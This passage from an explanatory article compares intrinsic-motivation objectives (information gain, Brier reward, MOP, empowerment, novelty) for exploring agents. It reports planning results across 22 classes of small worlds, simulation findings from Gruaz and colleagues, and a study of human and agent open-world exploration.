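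These are mathematical results about the best policies. Readers can check the small examples by hand, but the general theorems are harder to check. Viteri and colleagues say that AI assistants contributed throughout the work, including to the proofs. They provide machine-checkable versions of the proofs, which AI systems wrote.

### Planning in 22 classes of worlds

To compare objectives outside the hand-built examples, Viteri and colleagues computed policies for 22 classes, each containing four or eight small worlds. Each world has two actions and two possible observations. They compared information gain, the Brier reward, a count-based bonus and random actions with two objectives that directly minimise imitation error. One minimises the average error over all three-step plans, and the other minimises the largest error on any single plan. There are 128 such plans, because each specifies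 a first action, a second action for each of two observations and a third for each of four pairs of observations, making seven two-way choices.

A further test compared three-step policies on the hardest of the 32,768 four-step plans. The policy that minimised average error beat the Brier policy in 18 classes, tied in two and lost in two. But it lost in 15 classes to a policy that minimised the largest error while earning at least the same Brier reward.

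In another test, they chose one three-step policy per method as a reference and gave each method more steps. The table shows the number of classes, out of 22, in which each method's history could imitate all six references with an error of at most 0.02.

| What the policy optimises | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Count-based bonus | 3 | 5 |
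| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |
| Average imitation error | 4 | 14 |
| Largest imitation error | 4 | 16 |

The advantage of minimising imitation error appears only at five steps, and is partly due to these objectives optimising what the test measures. Viteri and colleagues designed the analysis after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark, with criteria they had set in advance, their objectives tied with the Brier reward in five of ten classes and lost to it in the other five. They don't claim that their objectives are better in general.

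The study also leaves out MOP, empowerment and visitation entropy. The evidence on these comes only from examples designed to separate variety from information. The examples show that the best policy can miss important evidence, but not how often it does.

### Agents that learn as they go

An agent may learn information during training that its final policy would miss. In the three-state example, an algorithm that restarts the agent many times would probably try TEST on some runs. Its training record would then contain the bit, even though its final policy always picks RANDOM. Viteri and colleagues note this and make no claim about learning algorithms.

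Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), simulated agents that started with no knowledge of their world and estimated its transition probabilities from experience. Most of their environments had 100 states, including four 16-state rooms connected by corridors. Some had a room where actions led to random neighbouring states, or a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave.

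Agents that sought information gain were usually the best at discovering states and learning the transition probabilities. Agents that sought novelty, meaning rarely visited states, covered the space most evenly. MOP agents did worse than both at discovery and learning, falling between surprise-seeking and random agents. They also tended to stay in the random room once they had learned enough about it.

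The estimates explain this change. To an agent that knows nothing, an untried action is equally likely to lead to any of the 100 states, so its entropy is ln 100 = 4.61 nats. A MOP agent with β above zero therefore tries new actions at first. As the agent learns, this entropy disappears where actions have predictable results and remains only in the random room. Information gain disappears everywhere, including in the random room.

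Empowerment did badly for the opposite reason. The outcome of an untried action looks completely random to the agent, so an unexplored region seems to offer no control, and the agent stays where it already knows what its actions do. Gruaz and colleagues call their measure "naive" empowerment because it uses the agent's own estimates of the transition probabilities, whereas earlier work assumed these were known.

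These simulations are closer to real exploration than the alarm machine, but they are a poor test of what MOP does best, because none of the environments involves starvation or death and an agent therefore gains nothing from knowing when to stop acting randomly. The ranking of the methods also changed with the layout. For example, novelty-seeking agents were among the best at discovering states when most of the world was a single corridor, but among the worst when it had many branches.

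Variety and learning may go together more often in richer worlds. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) reports that players who made more progress exploring an open-world environment had higher entropy and empowerment. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising slowly. The human sample was small, and the correlation doesn't show that seeking either quantity causes progress. Artificial agents trained on intrinsic rewards explored less well than adults, and they didn't reach higher entropy or empowerment than agents trained on ordinary task rewards.
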